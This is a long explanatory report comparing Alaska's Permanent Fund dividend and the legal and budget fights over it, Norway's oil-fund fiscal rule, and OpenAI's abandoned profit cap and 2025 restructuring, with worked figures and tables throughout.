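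The fund held $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The principal was $59.4 billion of this, with another $14.4 billion in gains on unsold investments. The earnings reserve held the other $18.1 billion. Profits from selling investments go to the earnings reserve even if the investments belonged to the principal, so gains on the principal become spendable over time.

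The constitution does not mention a dividend. The legislature created one in 1980, with larger payments for people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down as a violation of equal protection. The legislature then switched to equal payments, and the first, of $1,000 each, went out in 1982. Hammond hoped that a yearly cheque would give Alaskans a personal reason to guard the fund against politicians.

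### The formula

The statute sets the dividend in three steps.

1. The Permanent Fund Corporation, the state body that manages the fund, adds up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years and takes 21% of the total. The result can't exceed the latest year's income plus the balance of the earnings reserve.
2. Half of that amount moves from the earnings reserve to a dividend account.
3. The state's revenue department divides the account among the people who qualify, broadly everyone who lived in Alaska for the whole of the previous year.

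The 2017 dividend calculation starts with five years of net income, which came to about $14.8 billion. Of that, 21% is $3.1 billion, and half of that is $1.55 billion, or about $2,420 for each of 640,000 recipients. Administrative and related costs come out of the same pool and reduce the dividend to about $2,350, but the state paid $1,100.

The formula takes 21% of the past five years' total income, which equals 105% of an average year's income, and pays out half of that, or 52.5%. Because it uses five years of income, a bad year on the stock market lowers the dividend gradually over five years. A single gain of $1 billion adds $105 million to the pool in each of five years.

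Net income here includes interest, rent, company dividends and profits on sales, but excludes gains on investments the corporation still holds. The corporation could therefore reduce the income used to calculate the dividend by keeping shares that have risen, much as the trustee in an earlier example could cut a widow's income by buying shares with low dividends. The corporation says it manages the fund for long-term returns and does not target realised profits. The dispute over the dividend has not been about this, and legislators have had a much easier way to pay less.

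### The veto of 2016

Oil prices collapsed in the mid-2010s, and so did the revenue that had paid for most of the state's services. In May 2016 the legislature still voted an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker, who wanted to keep more of the fund's earnings for public services, vetoed part of this, leaving $695.65 million. The other $666 million stayed in the earnings reserve, and each recipient got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid.

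Overriding a veto of spending takes three-quarters of the legislature. Legislators met in July and didn't vote on an override.

Alaska's governor can veto or reduce an appropriation but can't increase it. A governor can therefore impose a small dividend with the support of just over a quarter of legislators, but needs a majority for a large one. For example, Mike Dunleavy, who succeeded Walker after the 2018 election, proposed a $3,000 dividend in his first year, with deep cuts to services to help pay for it. Legislators cut the dividend to $1,600 and rejected many of the spending cuts, according to Alaska Public Media's *In new budget, Alaska Gov. Dunleavy proposes big PFDs and sharp reductions* (2019).

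### Why the court said the dividend needs a yearly vote

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued over the veto. They argued that the formula moved the money automatically, so the legislature did not have to vote on it and the governor had nothing to veto.

The obstacle was a clause in Alaska's constitution that forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a special purpose. The framers thought earmarked funds would take spending decisions away from the legislature and the governor, who ought to weigh every program against the others each year. The court had held in 1982 that the clause covers revenue from any source, and neither side denied that the fund's earnings are state revenue. A statute that automatically reserved part of the earnings for dividends would therefore violate the clause unless the constitution made an exception.

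Wielechowski found the exception in the 1976 amendment. Voters had added the words "except as provided in section 15" to the clause, and section 15 created the fund and sends its earnings to the general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". He argued that the dividend statute was such a law. He also cited a 1976 House report that said this wording would give later legislatures "maximum flexibility" and listed a dividend among the possible uses.

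The court ruled unanimously against him in August 2017. It read "provided" in the clause to mean supplied, and found that section 15 itself supplies only one dedication, the deposit of mineral revenue into the fund. At most, section 15 might permit a later legislature to dedicate the earnings, which is not the same as providing the dedication itself. The phrase about other laws only allows the legislature to keep the earnings outside the general fund, as it did by creating the earnings reserve. The court reasoned that if the phrase allowed any dedication a legislature liked, the ban on dedicating revenue would have no effect.

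The judges also looked for evidence that people in 1976 had understood the amendment as Wielechowski did. They found none in legislators' statements, the ballot summary, or Hammond's newspaper column urging a yes vote. They thought such a large change to the state's budgeting would have caused some public discussion. They concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" unless voters amend the constitution again.

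Wielechowski's second argument was that Walker had in effect vetoed a law by striking out a reference to the dividend statute along with the dollar amount. The court replied that Walker had changed only the amount, not its purpose. It had allowed an earlier governor to veto bonus payments that a statute required for older residents.

The ruling's reasoning from the text is fairly strong, but the outcome was less predictable than that suggests. In 1980 the state's attorney general thought the legislature could probably pay dividends automatically, though he wasn't certain the court would agree. In a 1994 case about a different question, the court described the transfer to the dividend account as automatic. But the state's lawyers had warned in a 1983 opinion that paying without a vote might be unconstitutional, and the legislature had voted the money every year since 1982, apparently to be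 safe. The question hardly mattered for over thirty years because the stewards were content to pay the formula amount.

The ruling covered the veto and, as the Alaska Department of Law noted, also made lawful the legislature's own decision to pay less than the formula amount in 2017.

### The 2018 law

In 2018 the legislature began to use the fund's earnings for ordinary state spending and passed a law limiting how much it could take each year. The limit was 5.25% of the fund's average market value at first and has been 5% since fiscal year 2022. The average covers the first five of the six preceding fiscal years, so the limit for fiscal year 2027, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027, is based on fiscal years 2021 through 2025.

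| End of fiscal year | Fund value |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $81.5 billion |
| 2022 | $75.9 billion |
| 2023 | $77.6 billion |
| 2024 | $80.0 billion |
| 2025 | $84.7 billion |
| Average | $79.9 billion |
| 5% of the average | $4.0 billion |

The figures are from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Because the average covers several past years, $4.0 billion is only about 4.3% of the fund's value in June 2026.

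The law caps withdrawals, while the old dividend formula was meant to guarantee a minimum payout. The legislature kept the formula when it added the cap, and the two are based on different quantities. But the formula has not been binding since the court's ruling, and the dividend now gets what is left after legislators fund schools, troopers and Medicaid. Keithley, in *Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week*, argues that the statutes set aside the dividend first and leave the remainder for the government. A House member proposed a 2026 budget amendment along those lines, but the final budget did not include it.

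Annual withdrawals from the fund grew 40%, from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2019 to $3.8 billion in fiscal 2026. Over the same period, the amount paid to individual beneficiaries as dividends fell from roughly $1 billion, almost two-fifths of the withdrawal, to $685 million, or 18%.

The ceiling is also only a statute, so the legislature could withdraw more than 5% by a simple majority, though so far it has mostly not done so. It has been less careful about inflation. Because the principal doesn't keep its own investment profits, inflation erodes its value unless the legislature transfers money from the earnings reserve to compensate. In fiscal 2026 the legislature approved no such transfer, though the corporation put the amount needed at $1.5 billion, or 2.5% of the principal. That money is still in the earnings reserve, where a later legislature can spend it.

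### What Alaskans have received since 2016

| Year | Dividend per person | Energy relief included | Election in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | | Legislature |
| 2017 | $1,100 | | |
| 2018 | $1,600 | | Governor and legislature |
| 2019 | $1,606 | | |
| 2020 | $992 | | Legislature |
| 2021 | $1,114 | | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 | Governor and legislature |
| 2023 | $1,312 | | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 | Legislature |
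| 2025 | $1,000 | | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 | Governor and legislature |

The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirms the latest figure. Radio Kenai's *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD* reports that the 2025 dividend was the smallest since 1982, adjusted for inflation. The 2020 dividend was smaller in dollars, at $992, but it bought more.

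The payments have also fallen further behind the formula. In 2016, 2017 and 2024, Alaskans received about half of the formula amount, which The Alaska Current's *Gov. Dunleavy's budget proposes flat-funding schools* put at $3,429 for 2024. The $1,000 dividend in 2025 was only 26% of the formula amount, which *Alaska Budget*, from the National Association of State Budget Officers, estimates at $3,892.

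Legislators have tried simpler rules of thumb in place of the formula, but none could last longer than the majority that adopted it. In 2022 they gave half of the year's withdrawal to dividends, and in 2023 a quarter. A quarter of the 2023 withdrawal was about $880 million, enough for the $1,312 dividend plus costs. According to the Juneau Empire's *Balanced state budget next year can include a $1,535 PFD*, legislative analysts applied the same calculation early in 2024 and got $1,360, with an extra payment due if oil sold for more than $73 a barrel. By 2025 legislators had dropped the one-quarter share too.

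### Do election years raise the dividend?

The dividend rose in each of the three years with an election for governor, by $500 in 2018, $2,170 in 2022 and $200 in 2026. It averaged $1,633 in the six years with a legislative election and $1,226 in the other five.

Most of that gap comes from 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up oil prices and the state had money to spare. Without 2022, the election-year average is $1,303, barely higher than in other years. The 2016 and 2020 dividends were also among the smallest, although every House seat was up for election both times. Oil prices seem to explain the size of the dividends at least as well as elections do, and there are too few years to separate the two effects.

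The 2026 budget doesn't fit the election theory well either. An early House draft had no dividend at all, and a resident quoted by the Juneau Independent complained that this was happening "in an election year no less". The House then voted for $1,500 (Smith 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). A month later legislators settled on $1,000 plus $200 from an unexpected rise in oil revenue caused by the war in Iran. The House passed this final version 21 to 19, with the Republican minority asking for more.

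Legislators can also put a larger dividend in early drafts than they mean to pay. In 2025 the House majority included the full formula dividend in its first draft, and residents came to thank the finance committee. Andy Josephson, the committee's co-chair, acknowledged at the time that nobody intended to keep it, because it would have created a $2 billion deficit.

### Did the governor's 2026 figure follow the formula?

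In December 2025, *FY 2027 Budget at a Glance* (Alaska Governor's Office, 2025) proposed a dividend of $3,650 a person, which it called the full statutory dividend. *FY27 Fiscal Summary* (Alaska Office of Management and Budget, 2025) gives the total as $2,366 million, which works out to about 648,000 recipients.

*The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, by the Alaska legislature's non-partisan Legislative Finance Division, puts the cost of following the statute at $2,379 million, within 1% of the governor's figure. So his proposal did follow the formula, using forecasts of the fund's income for a fiscal year that was only half over. By May, the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote* put the formula dividend at roughly $3,800. Each additional $1 billion of income raises every dividend by about $160, so estimates made in December can easily be out by a few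 hundred dollars.

But Dunleavy's budget had a shortfall and needed $1.5 billion from the Constitutional Budget Reserve, the state's main savings account, which held about $3 billion. Legislators can normally draw from the reserve only with a three-quarters vote. The legislature's $1,200 is a third of the amount he proposed, or 27% without the energy payment.

### Dividends or services

The Permanent Fund now supplies most of the money that Alaska's legislature can spend freely. The corporation says it provides more than 66% of general fund revenue. The share is slightly lower in the governor's budget, at 64% ($4.0 billion of $6.2 billion). Most of the rest comes from oil. A full formula dividend would take 59% of the year's withdrawal from the fund.

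The dividend would also cost more than the state's two largest formula programs combined. Dunleavy proposed spending $1,307 million from the general fund on school funding and pupil transport and $747 million on Medicaid, a total of $2,054 million, which is $312 million less than the dividend. Legislators who want a smaller dividend usually make this kind of argument. Cathy Giessel, a state senator, urged an audience at Commonwealth North, a public policy forum, to think of the dividend as a large government expense rather than an individual cheque, because every $1,000 per person costs about $680 million. In KTOO's *Dunleavy's proposed budget requires $1.5B from savings* (2025), Josephson said that Anchorage's school district needed $75 million to keep its services as they were. That equals about $110 from each dividend.

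The legislature's analysts projected the state's finances if it followed every formula in its statutes, including the dividend, and let other spending grow with inflation. The deficit would be $1.8 billion in fiscal 2027 and over $2 billion a year from 2029. The Constitutional Budget Reserve would be empty by 2028, and if the legislature then covered deficits from the earnings reserve, that would run out by 2033. The principal would remain, but the state can withdraw money only from the earnings reserve, so both the dividend and the services the reserve helps fund would suffer.

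General fund spending on state agencies rose 5.5% between fiscal 2015 and 2026 but fell 16.6% after inflation, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Alaska Budget Update* (2026). The starting point was probably high, because fiscal 2015 came at the end of an oil boom. Even so, the withheld dividends mostly replaced lost oil revenue rather than paying for the expansion of government that Hammond feared and Jensen's theory predicts.

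The better argument for the dividend is that cutting it takes more from low earners than an income tax raising the same amount would. Alaska is the only state without a broad-based statewide tax, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division, so in practice legislators choose between dividends, services and a new tax. The division estimates that a 3% income tax without exemptions could raise up to $1,011 million a year. Cutting the dividend by $1,560 for each of 648,000 people would save the same amount. A single person earning under $52,000 would lose less from the tax than from the cut. A couple with two children would lose $6,240 from the cut, so they would lose less from the tax if they earned under $208,000.

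The comparison leaves out the federal income tax that recipients owe on the dividend, which means a cut costs many of them less than the state saves. But it also leaves out people who work in Alaska and live elsewhere, who would normally owe a state income tax but lose nothing from a dividend cut. Neither point changes the general result that the cut falls hardest on poor people and large families.

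Dunleavy has opposed taxes on residents, and his ten-year plan relied on about $1.6 billion in unspecified new revenue. Bert Stedman, the Republican co-chair of the Senate Finance Committee, complained that legislators had passed a revenue measure in 2025 and the governor had vetoed it. Neither side has been able to get both its taxes and its spending past the other, so cuts to the dividend have covered most of the gap between revenue and spending. The dividend is the largest item that legislators can reduce without closing anything, and since the court's ruling they need only vote for a lower amount.

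### Poverty and employment

Most research on the dividend covers the years when the state followed the formula. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, found that it substantially reduced poverty among Indigenous Alaskans in rural areas, though the effect shrank over time. After later cuts, a family of four received $4,000 in 2025, when the formula would have paid about $15,600. The difference of about $11,600 is more than a quarter of the federal poverty guideline for such a family in Alaska, which was about $40,000.

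Economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether the dividend led people to stop working by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, while the extra spending in local shops and services created jobs for others.

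These studies measure the effects of adding a dividend while oil was paying for state services. They do not compare what a poor family gains from another $1,000 per person with what it gains from the services the state buys with $680 million. The answer to that depends on which services legislators would cut.

### Putting the dividend in the constitution

After the court's ruling, only a constitutional amendment could secure the dividend. Two-thirds of each house must approve an amendment before it goes to the voters, so legislators would have to vote to give up their power to set the dividend each year. A constitutional convention could propose amendments without the legislature's approval. Some dividend supporters campaigned for a convention in 2022, but about 70% of voters rejected it, less than two months after the state began paying that year's $3,284 dividend.

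The Permanent Fund Corporation's trustees want a different amendment. They would merge the principal and the earnings reserve into a single fund with one limited yearly withdrawal, so that the legislature could not spend all the earnings. The withdrawal would pay for both dividends and public services, as it does now. Unless the amendment also fixed the dividend's share, it would permanently limit withdrawals without guaranteeing a minimum dividend, which would still depend on the yearly budget.

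## Norway's fiscal rule

Norway's fiscal rule limits withdrawals from the country's oil fund, and is meant to protect future Norwegians from present ones. Its nearest equivalent in Alaska is the 5% limit on yearly withdrawals, rather than the dividend. The money withdrawn goes into the state budget, where it helps pay for hospitals, pensions and defence. In the OECD's 2026 economic survey of Norway, Blöchliger and Jin put the fund at NOK 21,500 billion at the end of 2025, or about $370,000 for each resident, though no resident has a claim to any of it.

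### How the rule works

The state puts all its net income from oil and gas into the fund, which invests it abroad. Each year, a transfer from the fund covers the deficit in the rest of the budget. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the government expected to put in NOK 521 billion that year and take out NOK 452 billion, adding a net NOK 69 billion to the fund.

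Over time, the deficit without oil income should match the fund's expected return after inflation. If the forecast is right, the government spends the real return and the fund keeps its purchasing power. The ministry put the expected return at 4% when the rule began in 2001 and has put it at 3% since the 2018 budget. On a fund of NOK 20,500 billion, that change lowers the annual limit from 820 billion to 615 billion. Because the rate depends on a forecast, a government eager to spend could try to justify a higher one, though Norway has so far only lowered it.

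The ministry adjusts the deficit for the business cycle before comparing it with the fund. In a recession, tax revenue falls and unemployment benefits rise, so a limit on the unadjusted deficit would force cuts when the economy is weak. Suppose the limit is 600 and a recession costs the state 50. The government can then withdraw 650, and the adjusted figure, called the structural deficit, is still 600. In a boom, the adjustment lowers the amount the government can withdraw.

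The ministry also removes one-off items, which can matter more than the business cycle. In the 2026 budget proposal, the structural deficit was NOK 579 billion, 127 billion more than the actual transfer. Most of the gap came from a change in how employers pay over the tax they withhold from wages, which brought in unusually high revenue that year.

So the rule limits an estimate, and the ministry that makes the estimate also drafts the budget. In October 2025 the ministry estimated the structural deficit for 2025 at NOK 551 billion in 2026 prices. By May 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 531 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026), and the withdrawal rate for 2025 had fallen from 2.7% to 2.6%. That revision made the government look more careful than it had expected, but another could make it look less careful, after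 parliament had already approved the spending. The fund's value is much harder to dispute, because the fund consists mostly of listed shares and bonds.

The rule has no legal force. The ministry calls it a guideline, and parliament can depart from it in an ordinary budget vote. The law allows withdrawals from the fund only for the state budget and with parliament's approval, but it doesn't say how much can be withdrawn. No citizen could ask a court to stop a withdrawal of 5%, so only voters and rival parties can enforce the rule. They would find a breach hard to prove, because the rule sets an average over many years rather than a yearly maximum, and a government that withdraws 3.5% this year can promise to withdraw less later.

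### The record since 2001

Withdrawals exceeded the norm, which was then 4%, in the early 2000s and again in 2009, during the global financial crisis. The clearest breach since the cut to 3% came in 2020, when the government exceeded the norm to pay for pandemic measures, according to Blöchliger and Jin. They see this as a strength of the rule, which is meant to let the state act quickly in a crisis.

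To average 3%, a government that expects to withdraw more than that in bad years has to withdraw less in ordinary ones. The ministry estimates that withdrawing 2.7% in normal times leads to an average of about 3%. For example, eight years at 2.7% and two crisis years at 4.2% average 3%. The rate rises in a crisis partly because the government spends more and partly because the fund may have lost value, which makes the same withdrawal a larger share of it.

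Recent withdrawals have been close to 2.7% of the fund. The budget that parliament adopted in December 2025 planned to use NOK 584 billion in 2026, or 2.8%. In May 2026 the government proposed using 579 billion and reported a rate of 2.7%. The Norwegian government (2026) explained that the fund had been worth more at the start of the year than the budget had assumed. Using the OECD's figure of 21,500 billion for the end of 2025, the original 584 billion would also have been 2.7%. In June the government and four other parties agreed on a revised budget that used as many kroner as the December one. In *Enighet om revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026*, the governing Labour Party (Arbeiderpartiet) correctly described the 2.7% as well within the rule, but the rate had fallen because the fund had grown, not because the state was using less money.

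For 2027 the government proposed using NOK 608.4 billion, again 2.7%. Jens Stoltenberg, whose first government introduced the rule in 2001, presented the budget as finance minister on 7 October 2026, according to parliament's budget page, *Statsbudsjettet 2027* (Stortinget, 2026). The government has no majority of its own, and in November Labour and three other parties agreed on changes that raised the use of oil money by NOK 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The deal included cheaper dental care for people over 75, cheaper public transport and lower diesel taxes.

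Arbeiderpartiet's *Enighet om budsjett* presented the deal as responsible because the withdrawal was still 2.7%, as in the original proposal. The proposal implies a fund of roughly NOK 22,500 billion, so a tenth of a percentage point is about NOK 22 billion. The extra NOK 7.4 billion adds 0.03 points, too little to change a rate that politicians quote to one decimal place. Several additions of that size could pass before the published figure changed.

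The deal still lacked a majority on 4 December, three days before parliament was due to vote. It needed the support of the Green Party, which was holding out for stronger climate policy. ABC Nyheter's *Støre om krisen* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre's government might have to resign if the budget failed. According to ABC Nyheter's *Budsjettavtalen avgitt uten flertall* (2026), the figures were already locked when the finance committee sent the deal to parliament on 30 November, so further negotiations could add only political commitments without 2027 funding. Parliament could still reject the whole package.

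### The same percentage of a larger fund

A government can spend the same percentage of the fund each year and still come to depend on it more. The fund paid for 3% of public spending in 2001, according to Blöchliger and Jin, and 24% by 2025. The table compares two recent years, using figures from the ministry's 2026 budget proposal. The last row shows 2026 at the 2024 rate.

| Year | Fund at start of year (NOK billion) | Share used | Amount used (NOK billion) | Share of state spending |
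|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15,761 | 2.6% | 410 | 21.5% |
| 2026 | 20,500 | 2.8% | 579 | 26.8% |
| 2026 at the 2024 rate | 20,500 | 2.6% | 534 | 24.7% |

The share of state spending (excluding the state's own oil investments) financed by the fund rose by 5.3 percentage points in two years. About three of those points came from the fund's growth and would have appeared even if the government had not raised the withdrawal rate. The fund grew by 30%, while state spending grew by 14%. At a constant rate, the share rises whenever the fund grows faster than the budget, and the rule does not limit it.

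This makes the budget more vulnerable to a fall in share prices, as the ministry warns. If the fund dropped by 30%, from NOK 21,500 billion to about 15,000 billion, using 579 billion would mean withdrawing about 3.8%. Getting back to 3% would require cuts or tax rises worth almost 130 billion, about 6% of state spending. When the fund paid for only 3% of spending, a 30% fall would have cost less than 1% of the budget. The rule allows the government to adjust over several years, which makes the cuts or tax rises more gradual, but the government would keep withdrawing more than the expected return while the fund was down. Smaller swings are common. In 2025 the fund fell from over 20,000 billion in February to just under 18,000 billion in April, and recovered over the summer.

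Norwegian governments have used most of the new room in their budgets to expand public programmes, and much less to cut taxes. Blöchliger and Jin report that public spending as a share of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and shipping, is now the highest in the OECD. This overstates the gap with other countries because Norway taxes many welfare payments, and adjusting for that would lower its figure by around 5 percentage points. Still, they note that many transport projects have low or negative returns. This is a little like what happened at the oil companies in Jensen's study, which kept drilling because they had the cash. But Norwegian voters chose these governments, and may want more public services than people in other countries do.

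### Proposals for an additional rule

Blöchliger and Jin object to the present rule mainly because it encourages the government to spend more when the economy needs it least. Share prices tend to be high when the economy is doing well, and a rising fund gives the government more to spend. Once the government has committed the extra money to permanent programmes, it can't easily withdraw them when the fund falls.

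One proposal would keep the 3% guideline and add a spending limit set several years ahead. If a stock market boom raised the fund by 10%, the guideline would allow larger withdrawals, but the spending limit would not rise as a result. The extra money would stay in the fund unless the government used it to cut taxes. Iceland's 2025 rule deals with that possibility by taking tax changes into account.

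Denmark sets spending ceilings for three years and Finland for four, both adjusted for inflation. Sweden sets its ceiling three years ahead, not adjusted for inflation, and parliament can change individual programmes only within the total. Under the Swedish system, the parties to Norway's November deal might have had to pay for cheaper dental care and transport by cutting other spending.

Norway is almost alone in the OECD in planning its budget one year at a time. The usual defence is that oil income is too unpredictable for longer plans. Some people also worry that ministries would treat a multi-year spending limit as a guaranteed minimum. That worry seems reasonable, since a minister who has been promised a sum for next year has good reason to spend it. Blöchliger and Jin answer that research finds spending rules restrain expenditure more than deficit rules do. But countries that adopt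 a spending rule may already have decided to spend less, which may explain some of that effect.

The OECD had previously recommended a spending rule, but the government did not act on it. The government has since started publishing budget projections for 2027 to 2029, which could become the basis for a multi-year plan. The ministry has also written that it may be useful to study other ways of applying the guideline when the fund's value changes a lot.

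The Advisory Council on Fiscal Policy Analysis, which reviews Norway's budget policy, has suggested tying withdrawals to the cash the fund receives in dividends, interest and rent. This cash changes less from year to year than the fund's market value. By the ministry's figures, interest and dividends rose 14%, from NOK 403 billion in 2024 to an expected 461 billion in 2026, while the fund's value rose 30%. A strict version of the proposal would have been much tighter than the present rule, since 461 billion is 118 billion less than the government planned to use in 2026. Blöchliger and Jin object that it could prevent the government from running a large enough deficit in a recession.

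If the limit were based on cash income, politicians who wanted to spend more would also have a reason to press the fund's managers to buy shares that pay large dividends. The trustee could change the widow's income in a similar way, by changing the investments.

### Why the rule has lasted

Governments of different parties have kept the rule for 25 years, and it is widely accepted politically. Cross-party support matters more than it would if the rule were a law, because nothing else stops a majority from abandoning it. Governments also often have to negotiate their budgets with several other parties, which helps keep the rule in place. If the opposition also accepts the 3% limit, it can easily criticize a government that exceeds the limit without a crisis.

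The single percentage makes that criticism possible. Few voters could assess a structural deficit, but voters can compare 2.7% with 3%. Labour quoted the figure when it announced both budget deals in 2026, so it evidently expected voters to care. But a rising market can lower the percentage without any restraint by the government, as the 2026 figures showed.

The rule also lets the government spend less than the 3% limit. Based on the fund's value at the end of 2025, 3% was NOK 645 billion, and the government's revised budget used 579 billion. The fund could have lost about 10% of its value before the same spending reached the limit. A government that stays below the limit can absorb an ordinary bad year in the markets without cutting services or explaining a breach. The unspent money also stays in the fund for later generations, whom the rule protects.

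Much of the rule's success may be due to luck. For most of its history, the fund has grown so fast that governments could obey the rule and still spend more every year. In the OECD's baseline projection, which assumes no change in policy, the fund peaks in 2033 and then declines to around 110% of GDP by 2060, compared with around 400% at the end of 2025. The structural deficit would be 5.6% of the fund in 2040, almost twice the 3% limit. To stay within the limit, the government would have to cut spending or raise taxes by between 0.15% and 0.4% of GDP a year, especially over the coming decade. These projections depend heavily on oil prices and investment returns, and could easily be wrong. But if they are roughly right, politicians will for the first time have to choose every year between following the rule and keeping programmes that voters already have.

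## AI companies' promises to share profits: OpenAI's profit cap and the windfall clause

Norway adopted its rule when the oil money was already coming in, whereas promises to share the profits of artificial intelligence (AI) concern money that the companies have not yet earned and may never earn. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made the best-known promise in 2019, when it limited its investors' returns and assigned everything above the limit to a nonprofit. It gave up the limit in 2025, before it had any profits to distribute. Around 2019, researchers also proposed the windfall clause, a contract that would commit a company to donating part of its profits if they became enormous.

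### The 2019 cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a partnership that investors and employees could own stakes in, and left the nonprofit's board in control. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, which for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit owned any returns above the maximum.

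TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return up to $1 billion under the cap. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. An investment must grow about 36% a year to multiply a hundredfold in 15 years, so the first-round cap mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on a rare scale. Later investors negotiated their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits". At a cap of five times the investment, the same $10 million could return at most $50 million.

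OpenAI's profit cap limited what investors could take but did not guarantee the nonprofit a minimum payment. *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes an order of payment in which the earliest investors and employees are paid first and the nonprofit receives the surplus once the caps are reached. If the company kept reinvesting its income, the nonprofit would never receive that surplus. OpenAI did guard against one conflict of interest by letting only board members without a financial stake vote on payments to investors and employees.

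OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would let the cap rise over time. Even a rise that sounds modest can remove most of a cap's effect. If a cap of 100 times grew by 20% a year, it would pass 600 times within ten years, and an investment that grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it.

### The exchange of 2025

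OpenAI's next plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, opened a review that October and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. After they pressed the company, it agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI still removed its profit caps, saying in a letter about the change that its founders had not foreseen needing "hundreds of billions of dollars of compute".

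The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%. All of them now hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

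The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets.

### What the attorneys general required

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI has 28 paragraphs, most of which concern control and safety. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of shares, and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware obtained similar commitments.

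Neither state's conditions require the company to pay a dividend or the Foundation to spend anything. The closest requirement to a compulsory payout is that the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, AI models and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides.

OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters move out of the state. That list does not include a fall in the Foundation's financial stake, which shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to others. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If the Foundation bought none of those shares and nothing else changed, its stake fell from 26% to about 22% but rose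 in value to about $190 billion, because the company's valuation had risen.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks. The announcement sets no deadline. SmartAsset cites projections that from 2026 to 2030 OpenAI will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in, so dividends are unlikely to fund the commitment and the Foundation will probably have to sell shares. If the Foundation counted as a private foundation, the 5% rule would require it to pay out about $6.5 billion a year on a stake of $130 billion, but the state agreements do not address whether it does.

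Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". They therefore have a better-placed enforcer than charities hoping for grants from an ordinary foundation do. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired her own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, so she did not have to rely on OpenAI's figures. But she answers to Delaware's voters, a tiny fraction of the beneficiaries. The Foundation's directors are also expected to protect its interests, but at the time of the deal all but one of them were to sit on the company's board too. The agreements required a second director to leave the company's board within a year.

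### Which claim was worth more?

The official argument for the exchange is that the nonprofit immediately gained a large asset it could sell. Taylor described it as "a direct path to major resources" before artificial general intelligence arrives. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He compared the settlement to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money and accepts half, though he thought OpenAI's original plan would have been much worse. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* credits the negotiations with winning safeguards and leaves open how fair the deal was.

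The answer depends on how much the capped investors could have taken first. OpenAI negotiated those limits privately, so the table uses two possible totals. It shows how much the nonprofit would receive of all the money the company ever pays its owners, ignoring the warrant, later share sales and the time value of money.

| Total paid to all owners | Old structure, caps total $500 billion | Old structure, caps total $1 trillion | New structure, 26% |
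|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $700 billion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The first row matches the company's October 2025 valuation, and the second is close to the price in recent funding talks. With caps of $1 trillion, the old claim is worth more than the new one once the total passes about $1.35 trillion.

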